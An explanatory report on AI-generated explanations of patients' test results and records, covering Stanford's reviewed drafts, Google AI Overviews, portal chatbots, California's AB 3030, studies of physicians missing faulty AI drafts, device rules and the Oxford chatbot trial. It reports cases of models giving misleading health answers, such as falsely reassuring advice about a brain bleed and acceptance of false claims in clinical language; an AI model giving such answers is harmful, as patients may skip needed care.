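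At Stanford, an LLM drafts an explanation of a patient's blood test result, and a physician edits it and sends it to the patient. People who search Google instead often see an AI Overview, a summary that an LLM writes and no clinician checks for the reader. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading normal ranges for liver tests.

### What a reference range means

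Laboratories usually set a reference range by testing healthy people and taking the middle 95% of their values. One healthy person in 20 therefore falls outside the range and is flagged, and the chance of a flag grows with the number of measurements. A common US panel has 14 measurements. If they were independent, a healthy person would have a 51% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

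In 2024, patients of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville viewed about 830,000 results of common tests online, and 64% were flagged as abnormal (Steitz, Guide and colleagues, 2025, *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients*). Many of the patients were presumably ill, but a flag that appears on most results doesn't help people tell which ones matter.

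Alanine aminotransferase (ALT) is an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells. Laboratories often set its upper limit at around 40 units per litre. A value of 80 looks alarming, but fatty liver, a new medicine or hard exercise can raise ALT that far, and a doctor may simply repeat the test weeks later.

Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, asked 1,618 American adults to imagine that an ALT of 80 was their own result. Among those who saw it on a line marked only with the standard range, 55.8% said they would contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital. Among those who saw an extra mark at 160, labelled "many doctors are not concerned until here", 34.7% did. The extra mark therefore reduced needless alarm about an ALT of 80, and it hardly changed how urgent people thought a dangerous ALT of 360 was (5.32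 out of 6, against 5.44 without it).

The same idea made little difference for platelet counts, where a fairly small deviation can be serious. The mark at 160 also reflects clinicians' judgement about most patients, but a doctor may want to act at 80 if the patient has just started a drug that can damage the liver.

A value within the normal range can also matter. If a woman's ALT has been 15 for years and is now 38, it has more than doubled without being flagged. People with advanced scarring of the liver can have a normal ALT because they have fewer working liver cells to leak it. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Assessing liver function and interpreting liver blood tests* tells clinicians to consider blood test results together with possible causes, signs and symptoms, and warns that some patients have no obvious signs.

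Reference ranges also vary because laboratories use different instruments and methods, and many set a lower ALT limit for women than for men. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) lists age, sex, obesity, smoking, exercise, medicines and inflammation among the factors that affect laboratory results. Lustria and colleagues reviewed 39 studies and found that patients often struggle to judge borderline values and to know when they need follow-up.

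### Stanford's drafts

*AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) describes the tool that Stanford Health Care announced in January 2025. A physician orders a test, and the patient receives the result as soon as it is ready, as US law requires. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, then drafts a comment explaining the result in plain language. The physician reads the draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it, but can also write their own comment or send none. The tool covers blood tests, scans and biopsies.

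Ten primary care physicians tried the tool for a month, and 24 then used it for two more months. In a larger pilot from January to March 2025, 244 clinicians used it at least once. Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025) surveyed them for *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, and 93 replied. Among respondents, 85% found the tool easy to use, 72% found it useful for laboratory results, and 54% thought it was ready for broad use. Their median estimate was that it saved 1.1 minutes per result, with estimates ranging from 5 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost. Clinicians who tried it once and gave up were probably less likely to reply, so these figures may be too favourable.

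The clinicians' written comments were more critical, especially about accuracy, where 13 of 16 comments were negative. One clinician wrote that the drafts left some laboratory results "not addressed or incorrectly addressed". Another wrote that they sometimes omitted information about components of a test, which matters when a value is abnormal.

These comments are too few to estimate an error rate from, and Shah and colleagues did not report how many drafts contained mistakes or how often clinicians changed them. They also did not survey patients. Clinicians mostly thought patients liked the explanations, although one used the tool less because patients wrote back with more questions. Those questions could mean that the explanations had confused patients, or that patients had understood enough to want to know more.

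One clinician objected to drafts that said a result "is common for your age". The phrase has the same weakness as "a common finding" in the Munich scan report. Armitage quotes Aditya Bhasin, who leads software development at Stanford Health Care, as saying that physicians found the drafts reassuring when results were normal. Reassurance is usually appropriate then, but a patient with chronic hepatitis may need monitoring even when the latest ALT result is normal. The tool could retrieve earlier results, which helps with changes over time, but clinicians also wanted it to use more from recent visit notes.

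### Google's liver ranges

In its investigation, the Guardian searched Google for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Google's AI Overview listed tests and numbers but did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*.

Suppose a woman's ALT is 48, her laboratory's upper limit for women is 35, and a search summary gives a normal range of up to 55. She would conclude that her result was normal, although her laboratory had flagged it. Pamela Healy, chief executive of the charity British Liver Trust, warned that people with serious liver disease could be misled like this and skip a follow-up appointment. Many have no symptoms until a late stage, so they would have no other reason to go (British Liver Trust (2026)).

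The charity's policy director, Vanessa Hebditch, told the Guardian that a liver function test is a collection of tests. The Overview listed the tests in bold, which made it easy to miss that the numbers might not apply to the reader's own test. It also did not warn that a person can have serious liver disease despite normal results, which would be a problem even if the range were perfectly chosen.

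Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. It also said that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are accurate, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Google may well be right about the individual numbers. But a range on a hospital's website can be correct for that hospital's laboratory and wrong for a reader who was tested elsewhere, and checking the number against its source would not reveal the error.

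Google removed the AI Overviews for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests", and Gizmodo confirmed that both were gone. But The Independent reported that shorter searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced an overview. Google said it was reviewing those too. Removing overviews one search at a time cannot work well when people can ask the same question in dozens of ways.

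The British Liver Trust had noticed the problem in early 2025. That spring, 70 British health organisations pooled their concerns about AI summaries in *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report by the Patient Information Forum, which represents producers of health information. The forum presented the report to Google in July. Google removed the two liver answers about six months later, after the Guardian's coverage.

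It is unclear how many people such answers have harmed. In a survey of the forum's members, 49% had seen inaccuracies about their subject in AI Overviews, and nearly 1 in 10 had evidence that misinformation had affected their users. Members know their subjects well, but more than six in ten said they had lost website visits since AI Overviews began, so they have a stake in the results.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026). In November 2026, the British liver charity now called Liver UK signed an open letter with Macmillan, Cancer Research UK and others. They asked the government for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effects on patient safety and inequality (Liver UK, 2026).

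### Records, review and responsibility

A model that can read the patient's record avoids the most basic error in the liver answers, because the laboratory prints its own range beside the result. The model can also compare the result with earlier ones. A Google search for "the normal range" includes neither the laboratory's range nor the earlier results. The most useful response to that search would probably be advice to use the range on one's own report and to keep any follow-up appointment, even if every value is within range.

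An AI assistant can use a patient's record without a clinician checking its answers. In summer 2025, UC San Diego Health tested one in a copy of its patient portal. Patients could ask OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about their own results and get an immediate reply. Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*. The 131 patients who completed the survey gave the assistant 81 out of 100 for usability, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again.

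The researchers instructed the model never to invent results, but they did not record its answers, check them systematically or test what patients understood. In one example, a patient with several bowel polyps asked how worried to be. Tai-Seale and colleagues comment that one polyp was reassuringly benign but large enough to need continued surveillance, and that such a patient would benefit from knowing what to ask. An assistant that responds only to the patient's worry could fail to mention the need for surveillance.

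People without a degree were more eager to use the assistant again. This would be encouraging for equality, but the evidence is weak because only about 23 participants had no degree. Epic, which makes the portal and employs some of the researchers, has since started testing the assistant in thousands of simulated conversations. An AI grades the answers, and people periodically audit the grading. This should catch many errors, although simulated readers of discharge letters poorly predicted what less educated people understand.

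A physician may know things that aren't in the record, such as a patient's remark about taking a lot of paracetamol, a painkiller that can damage the liver. Physicians who send Stanford's explanations also sign them, so the patient knows whom to ask and who is responsible for a mistake. But review protects patients only if the physician notices the mistake. It took charities and a newspaper to get Google to remove two of its answers to the liver searches.

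### How accurately models explain results

Few recent studies have tested explanations of laboratory results written for patients. One of them, *LLMonFHIR* (2025), evaluated a phone app that answers questions about a patient's electronic records. Physicians scored the app's answers to a question about recent laboratory values, what they meant and how to improve them. The median score was 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 out of 5 for understandability, but scores on both ranged from 0 to 5.

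Much of the variation arose because the app sometimes failed to find the relevant results in the record. When that happened, the physicians rated its answer as neither accurate nor understandable. When it found the results, its summaries were generally precise, though it sometimes called values excessively high when they were just outside the range, the same mistake many people make with an ALT of 80. Stronger models would probably judge such values better, but they can't explain results the software doesn't give them.

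Researchers have tested newer models mainly on professional tasks. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 blood count reports from patients with blood diseases. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* (Ulutaş and Pekmezci, 2026), experts scored three models on diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety in 100 written cases. These tests are useful for doctors, but a typical portal user has a mildly abnormal value and wants to know whether it matters. A model could recognise leukaemia reliably and still alarm that person or reassure them too much.

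An LLM can also help patients without interpreting their results. In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026) had models use patients' records to write questions for the patients to ask their clinicians. A poor question does less harm than a wrong explanation, but the patient still needs a clinician who has time to answer.

### What review costs

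In one year, Vanderbilt released about a million results for the tests its study covered. If a clinician spent one minute checking an explanation of each result, the work would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly nine people working full time for a year.

Stanford's estimated saving of 1.1 minutes may not offset this. A draft saves time for a physician who would otherwise write a comment, but adds work for one who would have sent nothing. One Stanford clinician said the drafts covered results the clinician had often skipped before, and 42% of respondents felt motivated to send comments more often, which is good for patients but takes time. The estimate may also be too high. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that when clinicians used AI drafts to answer patients' messages, measured time savings were inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt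 less burdened. They also seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

Clinician review also delays the explanation. Of the results that patients at Vanderbilt viewed, they saw 69% before their clinician did, so a checked comment could not have been there when they first looked. *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* (Ruder, 2025) describes Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee whose doctor wrote the day after her results appeared that they were fine overall. That prompt message may have been all she medically needed, but it did not explain two flagged values, a high carbon dioxide and a low anion gap (a figure calculated from the salts in the blood). She asked about them and put her results into Claude while she waited for a reply.

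Vanderbilt had tried to avoid the delay by having its health literacy experts write general explanations in advance, which the portal displayed with the result. Patients sent a message within 24 hours for 17.5% of the results they viewed before the portal added them and 17.3% afterwards. People write for many reasons, so the explanations may still have improved understanding, which Steitz and colleagues did not test. But the explanations probably did not answer the question most patients had, which was what the result meant for them.

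An explanation in a portal also doesn't reach people who never open their results. At Vanderbilt, patients with commercial insurance viewed 88% of their results and uninsured patients 27%. White patients viewed 84% and Black patients 69%. Stanford's physicians could reach some of their own patients who don't open results by phone or letter. People with no regular doctor have nobody to check a draft explanation for them, and may have to rely on a search engine or a chatbot.

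## California's disclosure law and whether clinicians catch AI errors

Physicians at Stanford read an AI-drafted explanation before the patient does, whereas the portal assistant that UC San Diego tested replies immediately. California law treats these practices differently. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 1 January 2025 according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), requires health care providers to tell patients when generative AI (software, such as an LLM, that produces new text, sound or images) has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The exemption relies on reviewers catching errors, but in a test of AI-drafted replies to patients, primary care physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones.

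### What AB 3030 requires

The law, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), covers hospitals and other health facilities, clinics, and physicians' offices. It applies when they use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about "patient clinical information", meaning information about a patient's health status. This includes an explanation of a biopsy but not an appointment reminder or a bill. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), which supported the bill, records the amendment that narrowed it to clinical information.

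Each covered message must carry a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. In a letter or email, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. In an online chat or video, it must stay visible throughout, and in a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and the end. The law does not prescribe the wording, so each hospital can write its own.

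The duties in California's disclosure law do not apply if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The reviewer can be anyone licensed under the state's code for health professions, such as a nurse or pharmacist, and need not have treated the patient. The law does not define "reviewed" or require the reviewer to open the original record, so ten seconds of reading might be enough. But a professional translator who checks a machine translation, as the federal Section 1557 rule requires, is not normally a licensed health care provider. An LLM's translation of discharge instructions would apparently still need California's disclosure after that check.

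The State Department of Public Health regulates hospitals and clinics and can act against those that break the law. Physicians answer to the Medical Board of California or its counterpart for osteopathic physicians.

The exemption is defensible because a physician who corrects and signs a text takes responsibility for it, and a label saying that AI wrote it could mislead the patient about who is responsible. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to review their messages. But it removes the warning from every reviewed message, including those in which the reviewer missed an error.

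### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch such errors. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics and other sites around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Biro and Ratwani explain in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that one had a typing error and another gave outdated vaccination advice. A third misstated how urgent a possible blood clot was, and the fourth left out the possibility of diabetic ketoacidosis, which needs urgent treatment.

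Twenty physicians missed, on average, 66.6% of four faulty AI drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Each draft was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

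If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most 9 of them sent the draft unedited, then at least 4 edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that judged reviewers by how often they edited drafts would have counted these physicians as careful.

In the ketoacidosis case, the message described a child with textbook signs of the condition, but the draft reply gave general advice about stomach viruses. Only five physicians noticed the problem. Such advice can be accurate in itself, so checking each sentence would not have revealed the missing diagnosis. Reviewers had to think of ketoacidosis themselves, after reading a plausible alternative explanation.

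Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the accurate drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, since people tend to monitor a system less closely the more reliable it seems.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, supports this explanation. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

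Other studies found human review more effective. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a randomised trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an LLM's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified them, and together the cardiologists and the model produced fewer errors overall.

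The type of error probably explains some of the difference. Speech recognition tends to produce wrong words that look odd in their sentence, like the "changes in poetry" in the Seattle translations, whereas an LLM's mistakes usually read smoothly. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer must notice something that isn't there. Plain-language versions of records contain many omissions, so the simulation may be a better guide than the speech-recognition study to whether clinicians catch their errors.

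### Ten thousand explanations a year

Suppose a hospital sends patients 10,000 AI-written explanations a year, and 1% of them, or 100, contain a clinically significant error, which is close to the pooled rate for simplified radiology reports. If a clinician reads every explanation and misses two-thirds of the errors, the hospital corrects about 33 faulty explanations and sends out about 67. AB 3030 would not require the hospital to disclose that AI wrote those 67, because a clinician reviewed them.

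Different assumptions give very different results.

| Assumed error rate | Assumed share missed | Faulty texts | Corrected | Sent to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Two-thirds, as in the simulation | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| 1% | 12%, as with speech-recognition notes | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| 4%, as for severe factual errors in Munich | Two-thirds | 400 | 133 | 267 |

All three rows are based on the assumption that reviewers find every kind of error equally easily, correct what they find and add no mistakes of their own. Another assumption is that the error rate and the miss rate are independent, which is probably false.

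The simulation may understate how often clinicians miss errors in practice, partly because its errors were common, appearing in 4 of 18 drafts (22%). At an error rate of 1%, a clinician who checks 20 explanations a day would encounter about one clinically significant error a week. If reliable drafts make reviewers less watchful, the real miss rate could be higher than two-thirds. A more accurate model would then protect fewer patients from harm than its lower error rate suggests, because reviewers would miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

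The 1% is also uncertain because it comes from studies in which clinicians looked for errors, and clinicians miss some. They surely caught more than a physician clearing an inbox would, but if they found only half, the true rate would be 2%. An evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, gives another reason to doubt the low figure. In 12,999 sentences of LLM-written clinical notes, 1.47% were hallucinations, and 44% of those were significant. At that rate, 0.65% of sentences would contain a significant hallucination, and if errors were independent, so would about 12% of 20-sentence texts. Writing clinical notes is a different task from explaining records to patients, so the 12% is not an estimate for patient explanations.

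Because of other differences, physicians may miss fewer errors in practice than in the simulation. The simulation's patients were fictitious, so a missed error harmed nobody. A physician who has treated the patient may notice that a sentence doesn't fit, and a reviewer of a plain-language version can compare it with the record. Physicians may also accept drafts more readily in a simulation than in their own inboxes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live pilot in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

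The simulation involved only twenty physicians and four errors, too few to establish the true miss rate, but its results make it hard to argue that physician review catches nearly every error.

### Reviewing every text or only the risky ones

Having clinicians review every text is worthwhile even if they miss errors at the same rate as in the simulation. It would keep 33 patients a year from receiving a text with a clinically significant error, which most of them could not have detected.

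The objection is that review takes a lot of time and can create false confidence. At one minute per text, reviewing 10,000 explanations takes 167 hours, or about five hours of a clinician's time for each error caught. Poor drafts take longer. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). AI drafts often missed the clinical context and could add editing work (Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026).

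Review could also be more thorough than the law requires. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* proposes a study in which the treating physician checks each plain-language discharge document against seven categories of error. These include omissions, such as a missing warning or follow-up appointment, and simplifications that leave an instruction dangerously vague. With a list like this, the reviewer knows to look for missing information, but using it takes longer than a quick read, and busy staff may start ticking the boxes without checking the document.

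A hospital could instead have clinicians review only high-risk texts, such as a first report of cancer or a change in the dose of a blood thinner. They would then have more time for the explanations in which a mistake could do the most harm. But a person or a program would first have to identify those texts. A rule based on topic would have sent the stomach-virus draft to the family without review, because stomach viruses are rarely serious, even though the diagnosis it left out made the draft dangerous.

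Some hospitals check a sample of AI-written texts to estimate the AI's error rate. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-written clinic notes, or 4.7%. Sampling shows whether a model is getting worse, but it doesn't protect patients whose texts nobody checks. It can also underestimate the error rate, because reviewers can miss errors. If 1% of 10,000 explanations were faulty, a 4.7% sample would contain about five faulty ones. Reviewers who missed two-thirds of those would find one or two, and the hospital would estimate an error rate of about 0.3%.

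### Checking against the record with software

Software can compare every explanation with the record it came from. It might list each medicine, dose, diagnosis and appointment in the record, and flag any that the explanation omits or changes. Its great advantage is that it doesn't tire or become less careful after a hundred good drafts. It is also good at finding omissions. In Seattle, comparing the translated asthma plan with the English original would have shown that the translation's yellow zone lacked the instruction to take rescue medicines.

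If a checker flagged 80 of the 100 faulty explanations and wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,900 sound ones, clinicians would have 575 texts to read instead of 10,000, and about one in seven would contain an error. That is much closer to the proportion in the simulation than to one in a hundred, and the flags would also show reviewers where to look. But 20 faulty texts would pass unflagged, and reviewers would still miss some of the other 80. The 80% and 5% rates are invented for illustration, and a hospital would need to measure both on its own records before relying on the checker.

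The main weakness of checking explanations against the record is that an explanation can agree with the record and still mislead. In New York, the record contained both the heart condition and the water pills that GPT-4 wrongly connected. In Munich, nothing in the scan report contradicted the statement that fluid around the heart is "a common finding". An LLM checker can detect some wrong connections, but it may also make the same mistakes as the first model, particularly if both come from the same company. Strict matching flags harmless paraphrases, and if there are too many false alarms, clinicians will start to dismiss them unread.

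Software could also highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medicine names, for physicians to verify, as Biro and Ratwani suggest. This would probably have helped with the typing error, which was in the name of a medicine, according to Medical Economics. It would not have helped with the missed ketoacidosis, because the draft had no mention of it to highlight.

*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* raises the possibility of reversing the roles so that the physician writes and the LLM checks. The physician then has to think through the case before seeing the LLM's version. This suits notes that physicians must write anyway. For plain-language explanations, it would lose most of the time saved by having the LLM write, and many patients would get no explanation.

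### Labels and trust

The cheapest option is to release the explanation unreviewed with a label, as AB 3030 allows. The patient gets it immediately, knows a machine wrote it and can contact a human with questions. Without a label, patients often can't tell who wrote it. In a study by Nov and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues summarise, 392 lay people judged whether a human or a chatbot had written a reply and were right about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

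AI labels seem to reduce trust only a little. Cavalier and colleagues showed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee replies to three invented messages. Participants preferred the AI-drafted replies to those written by physicians, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. They liked the shortest disclosure best. In a much smaller study by Robinson and colleagues, volunteers rated replies as more empathetic when they were labeled as written by a human.

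Two physicians had reviewed and lightly edited the AI replies in Cavalier's experiment, so AB 3030 would not require a label on them. The experiment therefore suggests that hospitals could voluntarily label reviewed messages without losing much goodwill. It is weaker evidence of how patients would react to a label on an explanation of their own cancer scan that no clinician had read.

A more serious objection is that satisfaction and trust are the wrong outcomes to measure. A label improves safety if it makes patients question incorrect statements or call the clinic when they should, and these studies did not test that. A parent told that AI wrote the advice about stomach viruses would still have no way of knowing that the symptoms suggested ketoacidosis. If the label makes readers slightly less confident in everything, they may doubt correct advice as much as incorrect advice. With a label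 but no review, all 100 faulty explanations in the example above would reach patients, compared with 67 after review.

The exemption could also mislead patients who see labels on some messages into thinking that an unlabelled one was written by their doctor, or at least that it is safe. A label such as "AI drafted this and Dr Lee checked it" would be more informative than no label, and the law allows hospitals to use one.

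A hospital could combine these options by having software check every explanation, having clinicians read those it flags and all those about serious diagnoses, and stating on the label which checks each text has had. For a hospital with limited staff, this seems more promising than asking clinicians to skim 10,000 texts, provided the software has passed a test with known errors. Hospitals can test their reviewers the same way, by occasionally planting a faulty explanation and checking whether they catch it.

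California may eventually require more than having a clinician read AI output. AB 1979, a bill that was before the legislature in summer 2026, would require providers to take reasonable steps so that clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when AI informs their care, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill's author wrote that having a human in the loop "is not a panacea", citing a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a biased model. The record-software company Epic opposed the bill.

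### Medical-device rules in the US and Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also treats software differently depending on whether its recommendations go to a clinician or directly to a patient. By law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which include giving its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, states that software offering recommendations to patients or caregivers does "meet the definition of a device". In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), FDA staff give the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes.

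It is less clear whether explaining a record counts as making a recommendation. Telling a patient that "effusion" means fluid probably doesn't, but telling them the fluid can wait until the next appointment looks much more like a recommendation, and a chatbot can do both in one conversation. Even if the software is a device, the FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements for low-risk functions. The guidance is not binding and does not settle the question for plain-language versions of records.

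In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether telling users to "talk to your doctor" makes a patient-facing tool any less directive. The agency acknowledges that some users may be unable to recognise wrong answers. It proposes to judge risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Under that approach, explaining a normal cholesterol result would carry much less risk than advising whether chest pain can wait.

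The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper and does not change policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper does not explain which functions count as devices, and formal policy could be months or years away.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A tool that only rewords a discharge letter may fall outside the regulation, but it is more likely to cover one that assesses what a result means for a particular patient. AI in medical devices can also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which requires risk management and human oversight, among other duties, for high-risk systems. An amending law in force since 27 July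 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028 (Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*).

The AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content apply sooner. Systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026 must comply by 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The mark must be machine-readable, so it helps software recognise AI text but may not help a patient reading a printed letter.

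AB 3030 binds health care providers, so it does not cover Google's AI Overviews or a general chatbot that a patient uses at home. Medical device law in the US and Europe also depends heavily on what the maker says its software is for. A company that sells a general assistant and states that it is not for medical use may therefore avoid rules that would apply to a hospital's own tool, even if both give a patient the same explanation of the same scan.

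## The Oxford trial: what happens when lay people question a chatbot

Nobody checks what a general chatbot tells a patient at home, and the patient has to supply both the facts and the question. Researchers led from the University of Oxford tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the UK. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots given the whole case nearly always recognised the illness, but people who used the same chatbots named it only about a third of the time. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

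### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

The researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. In one, a young man developed a severe headache after a night out. In another, a new mother was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants imagined having the problem at home and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as treating it themselves, seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had already decided the right course of action.

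The researchers randomly assigned each participant to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group that could use any source. Most of the control group used a search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. When people used the models, they did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases. The success rate was therefore nearly two-thirds lower for conditions and about a fifth lower for level of care. The smaller drop for level of care isn't reassuring, because the models alone were wrong almost half the time.

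According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people who used search engines named the condition correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with about 35% for chatbot users, a statistically significant difference. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgement. That is fair for naming an illness, but for deciding what to do next, which matters more for safety, they report only that chatbot users did no better than the control group.

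### Where the right answer was lost

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect answers. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, attributes about half of the mistakes to what users typed. If that estimate comes from the 30 conversations, the true share could be from about a third to two-thirds.

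One participant whose scenario described gallstones told a model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News that people tend to give information gradually. That works with a doctor, who will ask follow-up questions, but GPT-4o and the other models often answered straight away.

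Even a complete description did not guarantee a good result. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. Science News adds that participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Choosing well among several possible causes takes the medical knowledge that a person hopes to get from the chatbot.

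Bean and colleagues also found that neither multiple-choice medical exams nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. Simulated readers of discharge letters had similar limits.

### Two descriptions of one headache

The Star reproduces what two participants wrote to GPT-4o about the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed into the space around the brain). The first participant reported a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. It recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids, an over-the-counter painkiller, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

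The second participant wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, mentioned the stiff neck and the trouble with light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o replied that this could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and told the participant to go to the emergency room or call an ambulance.

Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences". But "suddenly" matters medically, because a headache that reaches its worst almost at once is the classic sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor would therefore ask how the pain began. The first participant left out the most important fact, probably without knowing it was important.

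GPT-4o's answer to the first participant was also poor, given the symptoms described. A stiff neck and pain from light are reason enough to consider meningitis, which the model mentioned to the second participant. The first answer also contained no questions, though it could have included one about how fast the headache came on. The user and the model therefore both made mistakes, and it is hard to say which mistake kept the participant from the right answer. Chance may also have played a part, because an LLM can give different answers to the same message.

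### What carries over to medical records

Someone asking about a record doesn't have to put a sensation into words. A discharge letter after a brain haemorrhage would normally describe how the headache started, and a patient who pastes in the whole letter includes that detail without needing to know that it matters. Missing details should therefore be less of a problem with records than they were in the Oxford trial. Details can still be missing if the patient pastes in only part of the letter or asks about a symptom that began after it was written.

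The models' trouble with levels of care applies more directly to medical records. They had every fact in the scenario and still chose the right action only 56.3% of the time. A patient with a flagged blood test or an unexpected scan finding often asks a similar question about whether to call someone today, wait for the appointment or do nothing. Newer models are probably better at this, but giving a model the record does not by itself solve the problem.

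The reader must also know what to ask. A patient who asks only about the antibiotics in a discharge letter may get an accurate answer and never hear about a follow-up scan. Duke's patients didn't have to ask anything, because they read a text that GPT-4 had already written, and they understood it much better than the original. The Oxford participants had to run the conversation themselves and did no better than people with a search engine. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast is a reason to prefer explanations that include the important points without the patient having to ask.

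Pasting in a record can also add a new risk, because models are more likely to accept false claims written in clinical language. Live Science describes a test in which models accepted false medical claims about 9% of the time when the claims were in casual, Reddit-style language, but 46% of the time when the same claims appeared in formal clinical language, such as a discharge note. One note advised drinking cold milk every day for bleeding in the oesophagus. Few real records contain anything so absurd, but many contain ordinary mistakes, such as an old diagnosis copied from an earlier note, and a chatbot may well explain those as facts.

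### Trust in wrong answers

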